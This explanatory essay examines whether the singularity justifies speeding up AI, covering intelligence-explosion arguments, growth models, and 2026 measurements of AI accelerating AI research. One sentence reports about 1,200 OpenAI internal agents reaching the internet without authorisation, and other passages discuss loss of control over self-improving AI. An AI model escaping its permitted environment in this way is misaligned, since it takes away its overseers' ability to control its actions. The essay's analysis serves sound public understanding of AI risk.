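# The singularity as an argument for speeding up AI, and the dispute over whether AI can be slowed

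## What is the argument from the singularity to speeding up AI?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people drive technological change so fast that people can no longer predict or direct it. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for example by going to infinity. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, applied it to human history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later wrote down, though he seems to have meant only that ordinary progress kept getting faster. The present meaning comes mostly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) tied the singularity to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded". He said he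 would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The usual account of how the singularity would happen is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, each round faster or larger than the last. The statistician I. J. Good gave the reasoning in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and the machine it designed could do the same again. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is roughly what people now call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it would probably arrive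 within the twentieth century.

In today's version of the argument, an AI system may only have to beat people at AI research, not at everything, to start the loop. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build the next, more capable models, and it is "full" when no human takes part. Developers already practise the partial kind. According to a University of Cambridge paper reported in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

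Those companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts itself to improve its answers. This takes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, so a government can count or withhold it much more easily than it can ideas. Both human researchers and AI systems that do research need compute for their experiments.

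It is unclear whether the singularity has already arrived, because nobody has agreed on a threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he was placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' is near*, which seems to mean that it had not yet arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that it had begun, in a speech he reprinted in *Import AI 477* (2026). The label matters little to the case for speeding up AI, which depends on the mechanism, AI that builds better AI, and on what people can do about it.

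### The four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI that can do AI research will improve itself until it reaches superintelligence.
2. Nobody can prevent this, or delay it by much.
3. The result will be hugely valuable, or it matters greatly who gets there first.
4. So we should speed it up.

Step 1 combines several predictions. AI has to take over all of AI research, not just the coding. Each generation of models then has to make the next one arrive faster or turn out much better, and this has to continue until superintelligence. A reader can easily accept the first prediction and doubt the last. Sanders notes that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, citing limits on computing power and energy, and the complexity of the real world.

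Step 3 gives two different reasons to hurry, joined by "or." The first is the size of the benefits. Altman expects "enormous" gains to quality of life from faster science and higher productivity, and on this view each year of delay means a year without the resulting cures and wealth, whoever builds the AI. The second is rivalry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, mentions the growing stake that countries have in developing the most capable systems. If the reason is rivalry, speed matters only relative to the other side, and a slowdown that held both sides back equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. An objection to one reason may therefore not apply to the other.

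Step 4 is a recommendation, while the other three steps are claims about the world and about value. An accelerationist here is someone who holds that AI development should go faster than it otherwise would. That is a stronger position than opposing a ban or being content with whatever pace the market sets.

### Four readings of "cannot be slowed"

Step 2 does most of the work, and it is also the vaguest of the four. The inevitability thesis, the claim that nobody can stop or slow AI development, has at least four readings:

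1. Superintelligence will come eventually.
2. No single actor can change the date at which it comes.
3. No feasible coalition can change the date.
4. The date is fixed whatever anyone does.

To compare the four readings, suppose that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody tried to slow it. Reading 1 is true whether it arrives then or a treaty delays it until 2080. Reading 2 is true if any one company or country could drop out without changing the date, because the others would carry on. Reading 3 is true only if even the widest alliance that governments could realistically form (perhaps the United States, China and the countries that make the chips) could not change the date. Reading 4 is true only if superintelligence would still arrive in 2030 even if every AI laboratory closed tomorrow.

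Anyone who accepts reading 4 must also accept readings 2 and 3. Reading 1 is separate because it concerns whether superintelligence will come, not when. By itself, it doesn't support the claim that AI cannot be slowed.

Each reading also needs its own kind of evidence. The history of invention bears on reading 1. Reading 2 depends on how close rivals are behind the leader. Reading 3 depends on diplomacy and enforcement, and the word "feasible" leaves plenty of room for dispute, since what governments will agree to depends on how frightened they are. A single policy that moved the date by a year, in either direction, would refute reading 4. Reading 4 also fits badly with the conclusion in step 4, since nobody can bring forward a date that can't be changed.

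Writers can easily slide from one reading to another without noticing. *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) for their company Mechanize, is a clear example. Its title and opening suggest reading 4, since it describes the course of civilization as fixed regardless of what people choose now. A few lines later it allows that barriers can "delay the inevitable", which leaves only reading 1. It ends by urging readers to accelerate, which makes sense only if the date can move.

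### Who holds which steps

Vinge accepted step 1 and something close to reading 3, since he thought progress would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, but he did not call for speeding it up and considered human extinction possible. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, did more than anyone to put dates on the hopes in step 3. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that favours the fastest possible technological progress, especially in AI. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Its early manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, commits followers to hastening a "technocapital singularity". The founders of Mechanize, a start-up, came from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, according to Fortune. They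 argue for steps 2 to 4 from the automation of labour in general and rely little on self-improvement.

Many people accept step 1, or at least take it very seriously, but draw the opposite conclusion. The most prominent example is the Cambridge paper of September 2026. As Stan reported, its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Clark of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity. They hold that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less and bring medical cures forward by years, so they accept much of step 3 too. But they also warn that people could lose control of AI systems, which at the extreme could lead to human extinction. They want governments to prepare now, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action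 may close".

Altman has moved in the same direction. He and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a statement that calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan as an agreement among AI laboratories, with safeguards before each increase in capability. A week later Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had come to this conclusion with regret. He said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high".

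According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman asked for "common limits" on how fast and how far AI may go. He would not need common limits if he thought his own company could set the pace, so he seems to accept something like reading 2. But proposing them would be pointless if no coalition could change the date, so he must think reading 3 is false, or at least worth testing.

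### Who gains from the story of inevitability

Some critics ask why so many people in the AI industry find step 2 convenient. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2025) writes that when technology leaders declare that nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and that their warnings cast them as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that calls for vast investment and very little regulation.

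O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, investors put money into AI because superintelligence seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their national champions. Other kinds of AI research go short of funds, which leaves fewer alternatives, and the future comes to resemble the forecast. Each company excuses its haste by saying that a rival might be less careful. If the bet succeeds, the firms and their investors keep the profits, but if it fails, the public pays much of the bill for data centres and retooled industrial policy. He also thinks talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI does today, such as to warehouse workers managed by algorithms and people who screen violent material for AI training.

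Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses effective accelerationism and its rival, effective altruism, as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* discusses the work of the scholars Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who object that debates about AI still grow out of 1990s science fiction, especially Vinge's, which predates today's language models by decades. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Kulveit considers the Mechanize essay the sort of reasoning that clever people produce to convince themselves that they are the heroes.

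The Mechanize essay is an easy target because it closes with a recruitment notice for software engineers, but an interested party can still be right. The profit motive doesn't explain everyone, either. Vinge had no AI company to promote in 1993. O'Sullivan's theory also doesn't easily explain executives who ask for limits on their own work, as Altman now does. O'Sullivan can reply that such warnings are part of the same performance, and he says nearly that in his essay about Altman's earlier ones. But then a call for speed and a call for restraint both count as evidence for the theory, and it becomes hard to say what would count against it.

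Events since O'Sullivan published in December 2025 have weakened two of his points. He argued that human-level AI has stayed "a couple of decades" away since the middle of the last century, and Good's missed forecast fits that pattern. But according to Anthropic's figures, which the Cambridge paper cites and Stan repeats, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did under only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The figures are self-reported, but they are a measurement of present work rather than a forecast. O'Sullivan also believed that the logic of the race rules out any genuine pause. OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models, after about 1,200 of its internal agents reached the internet without authorisation.

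O'Sullivan's account of the self-fulfilling forecast is stronger, and it matters more for the argument. If people invest in AI because of the prediction, the date depends on funding decisions that they could make differently, and reading 4 is false. This is a much weaker objection to readings 2 and 3, because once several rich companies are in the race, the departure of one may change little, whatever first persuaded the investors. O'Sullivan's remedies include international agreements on the most dangerous research, which can work only if reading 3 is false. An account of who profits from talk of inevitability cannot show that it is.

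## How would an intelligence explosion work, and has one begun?

In 1965, Good argued in a few lines that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) treats this passage as perhaps the best-known statement of the idea he is attacking.

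"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good gives a reason to think that the machine could design a better one, but not that it would be much better or that the job would be quick. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good said, but none is ever much more than 20% more intelligent than the first. Good therefore also needs the premise that the gains don't shrink too fast from one round to the next, and he doesn't argue for it.

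The philosopher David Chalmers brought that premise into the open in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument, slightly shortened, goes:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
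3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Premise 2 depends on people making the first AI by a method they can extend, as they can usually extend a computer program. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but people can't extend that method to produce superhuman intelligence. Premise 3 depends on an increase in intelligence bringing a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can always design another that is 10% more intelligent again, the gains compound, and after 73 rounds the last machine is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. The thesis is false in the shrinking series above.

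A "defeater" is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones, and Chalmers includes deliberate prevention. His version of step 1 therefore describes what happens if nobody stops the process, and gives no support to step 2. His timescales were also longer than the ones people have in mind now, since by "before long" he meant something like centuries and by "soon after" something like decades.

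### The growth model

Economists who study invention have an equation that replaces the proportionality thesis with something people can try to measure. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt ∝ R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is normally below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

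Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to R^λ / A^β. If research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as the software gets better, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Human researchers can keep the growth rate steady only if their numbers keep growing, and there is a limit to how fast companies can hire.

If AIs do the research, making the software twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Better software speeds up progress by supplying more researchers, but slows it by leaving them harder problems. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

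If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.5. Each time the software doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^0.6, about 1.52, and the harder problems multiply it by 2^−0.4, about 0.76. Together they raise it by 15%, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes a little over five. In the mathematical form of the explosion, the times keep shrinking by this ratio, and infinitely many doublings fit into just under four years, about 7.7 times the length of the first.

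Swapping the values makes λ 0.4, β 0.6 and r about 0.67. Each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion.

No real software can become infinitely good, so the equation must stop holding at some point, and the practical question is how many doublings come first. The change at r = 1 is also less abrupt than it sounds. If the first doubling again takes six months, software with r = 1.5 improves a thousandfold in about 35 months, while software with r = 0.67 takes ten years. The slower case is not a singularity, but most people would still find a thousandfold improvement in ten years alarming.

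### Estimates of r

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made one of the fullest attempts to estimate r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden give a central estimate of 1.2 for when AI takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They expect r to fall later, as software approaches the limits of what it can do with a given chip. Combining these guesses with others, they think there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

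The range matters more than the central value, because it covers everything from progress that peters out to growth faster than in the worked example. Researchers at Epoch AI had already tried to estimate r from the history of particular kinds of software. They got a value below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Research effort, chips and software have all grown together for years, so it is hard to tell from the record how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) calls for new experiments to settle the matter.

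### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the claims about how fast their intelligence would grow. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would need twenty. He says this is why most advocates have assumed faster growth, usually hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as the growth model does when r is above 1. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim starts with a very low probability and so needs very strong evidence.

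He also points out that fast growth usually stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a famous model published in 1960, it reached infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A defender of the explosion can reply that the growth model gives a reason for the acceleration as well as fitting past data. But economists have offered the same kind of reason for population growth, in which more people have more ideas and those ideas help feed more people. That loop worked for a long time, until richer people started to have fewer children. A feedback loop in AI could also break down for a reason nobody had considered.

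Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but for fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. To keep up that pace from 1971 to 2014, the industry had to offset an eighteenfold fall in its research productivity.

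This shows only that β is above zero, which the growth model already assumes, not that r is below 1. The chip example suggests that r was above 1. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research became eighteen times less productive while the pace held steady, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the chips, so r was about 5. At that value, chips able to do their own research would have produced an explosion, though Thorstad uses them as an example of diminishing returns.

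That calculation makes many assumptions, the biggest being that only research effort mattered, and progress in AI software may resemble progress in drugs more than progress in chips. Still, it shows that listing fields in which ideas got harder to find isn't enough to settle the question. Settling it requires comparing how much harder ideas got to find with how much extra research effort the better technology could supply.

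Bottlenecks are a separate worry, because one slow but necessary step limits how fast the whole process can go. If AI did 90% of the work of research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. The usual reply is that AI will take over more of the work as it improves, so the human share will keep shrinking. That answers the worry for tasks AI can do, but research also needs things that thinking can't supply, such as chips for experiments.

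Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than step 1 requires. The hypothesis he attacks is that machines will grow to several orders of magnitude above human intelligence, but superintelligence in the usual sense might take much less growth. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect superintelligence within a few years. And he wrote before anyone had measured AI speeding up AI research at a leading company.

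### What companies measured in 2026

The simplest measurements are of code output. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude, the company's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Favaro and Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for its full form, and write that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable. People at Anthropic still set the goals, though they no longer need to supply the method. Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

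An eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has tried to estimate from the figure how much faster researchers have become, and the discussion of his post shows why this is hard. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and the other half on work that each piece of code required. Even if coding became instant, they could only produce twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the other work also got faster or that people now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write in the past. They may be testing many more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

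OpenAI has instead counted the tasks finished by agents, AI systems that carry out jobs of many steps by themselves. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in March, agents working without human help finished 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they finished 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

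These gains are large for seven months, but very uneven. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded by themselves 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A research project needs many kinds of work, so the tasks agents do badly may slow the whole project. The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices could affect the comparison. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit them, and understates it if researchers started handing over harder work.

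More activity by agents also does not necessarily produce more science. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August and rose along with the use of its coding agent. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the supply of compute grew a lot over the same period. The extra compute alone would have allowed more experiments.

METR has good reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI has sped them up. In its randomised trial of early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, but the developers believed they had worked faster. In a February 2026 progress report, METR found that newer models do give a material speed-up, but that the trial no longer works properly. Some developers refused to take part or kept back tasks because they didn't want to do that work without AI, and others ran several agents at once, which makes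 it hard to time a single task. The true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. In May, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured overall improvement in models rather than work on individual tasks. Anthropic gave METR's investigators extensive access to its internal data, and they found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before. They used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor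 of 3. They guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress is substantial, even compared with an eightfold increase in code. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms. Suppose each accounted for half of the earlier progress. If total progress is now twice as fast and compute grows only as fast as before, algorithms must be improving three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

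Better algorithms require both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling progress with the same compute then takes nine times the research labour, and doubling it takes four times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace rises every month. She roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She compares this to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, which is worth a good deal more than having ten times the staff.

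Speeding up researchers' tasks does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. In Cotra's model, if researchers did everything ten times faster, models would improve only twice as fast.

Reports from AI companies disagree on whether tenfold is believable. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, which is close, but METR's own research gives reason not to rely on such reports. OpenAI's figures suggest something smaller. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher there said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If six people with the agents are worth ten without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. The two companies asked different questions, and OpenAI's researchers may have assumed that they would still have older agents if they lost the best ones. Even so, the gap between 1.7 and 12 is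 so wide that one of these numbers probably doesn't measure what it appears to.

A faster pace could also have other explanations. In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong Anthropic model's scores might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not keep repeating. An earlier acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. After the first ones appeared in September 2024, the best scores on the public index rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, while models of the older kind gained only 6. A new technique can therefore raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI adds that the gains may be smaller in areas where correct answers are harder to check than in mathematics and programming.

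METR's estimate that AI causes most of the current acceleration is an answer to these doubts, but outsiders can't follow the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help rival developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out about two weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May it told the company that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

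Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

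### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project substantially shortened its timelines. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines than before in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers but no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

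Their main reason was METR's report. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7 times. (They seem to have taken 2 to the power 0.8. The same calculation on the ends of METR's range gives roughly 1.2 and 2.4.) Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

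| What they extended into the future | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

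The five dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of the methods use data from the same company over roughly the same year, and if METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates shift together. The first three methods are somewhat cautious because they leave out any further acceleration from automation, which is what an intelligence explosion consists of. The full model includes that acceleration and gives the earliest date. But Lifland and colleagues had to force it to match a result that was very unlikely under the model, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it had been wrong.

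Their forecasts have moved a lot this year. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an earlier milestone, at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Forecasters are right to revise their dates as evidence comes in, but the size of this change suggests that next year's evidence could move them a long way again, in either direction.

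Ramez Naam thinks forecasts of this kind rely on the wrong charts. METR has long measured the "time horizon" of AI models, the length of task (in human working time) that they can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months and that one of its models reached 12-hour tasks by early 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such benchmark results with what OpenAI and Google report about real work done in-house. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that forecasters infer from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by more than a factor of 100 in both cases, and in OpenAI's data the gap widened between June and October.

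Naam's comparison seriously weakens any forecast that treats benchmark tasks like real ones, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, and tasks inside a company often have neither. It weakens the November forecast less, because that forecast relies mainly on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Lifland and his colleagues had themselves complained of "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method in August. The two findings can also both be true, since agents that fail at most long tasks can still save researchers a great deal of time on short ones. But Naam's comparison is a reason to doubt that the last parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first.

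Partial recursive self-improvement is therefore under way, and it is already changing the pace of AI progress at one leading company. In the growth model, though, an explosion requires the pace to keep rising because the AI keeps getting better. One of the runs by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. If those figures are right, the speed-up is growing quickly, as it would early in an explosion. But it would also grow quickly for a while, then level off, if companies were simply automating the easiest parts of research.

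According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But in Cotra's model, AI labour has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double its old rate. Raising the rate further takes even more labour, and the extra researchers would compete for the same chips to test their ideas.

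## Could a shortage of computing power hold an explosion back?

AI researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without testing it. They train one small model with the change and another without it, then repeat the comparison on larger models, because some improvements disappear as models grow. Each test occupies chips for hours or weeks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and that the final training of released models took the other 10%.

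An AI company could add AI researchers much faster than chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the Cambridge paper that Hinton and Bengio helped to write, gives a rough estimate of how many a company could run. It divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the 500,000 or so that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. The result is 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models.

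If a company with 2,000 human researchers added 20 million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, each researcher's share of the experiments would fall to about a ten-thousandth, and most of them would be waiting to run one. This is the compute bottleneck, the limit on AI progress when research effort grows but the compute for experiments does not. If the bottleneck is tight enough, step 1 of the argument fails even though AI can do all the research.

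### How well can researchers stand in for chips?

Researchers who are waiting for chips can still do useful work, such as designing the next experiment more carefully. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that keeps its costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher.

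Economists often put σ into a formula called the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

P = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

P is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If K stays at 1, P therefore can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Unlimited researchers could then raise the pace of progress at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and at most 512-fold if σ is 0.9. At 512 times today's pace, a year's progress would take about 17 hours.

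| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used for Anthropic. The table also shows why σ is hard to measure. Ten times the labour produces almost the same result at σ = 0.9 as at σ = 1, and the results differ greatly only after a larger increase in labour than any company has yet made.

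METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against the lowest values of σ. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour could produce the tripled pace at the top of Cotra's range. At 0.7, tripling the pace would take about 26 times the labour, more than double the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. So either σ is well above 0.5 in AI research, or the equal weights are wrong, or the acceleration is smaller than it appears.

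### One set of data, two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), was the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and Whitfill and Wu examined how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response.

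They first estimated σ by counting compute directly and got 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute easily and there is no ceiling. They then counted "near-frontier" experiments instead, which are close in size to the training runs of a company's best models. Those runs had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers is worthless without adding experiments.

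Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is right, and their data are limited. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the assumption doesn't distort the estimates. If the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the near-frontier one could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

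The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold under which limited compute puts a ceiling on the speed-up. That ceiling might not matter in practice for a long time, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still allows a speed-up of roughly 300-fold.

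In the long run, it does matter whether the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above or below 1. If it is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If it is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to research, the r of the growth model. At exactly 1, extra researchers count only in proportion to labour's weight in the formula. If labour and compute have equal weights and r measures the return to both together, r would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 for an explosion to happen.

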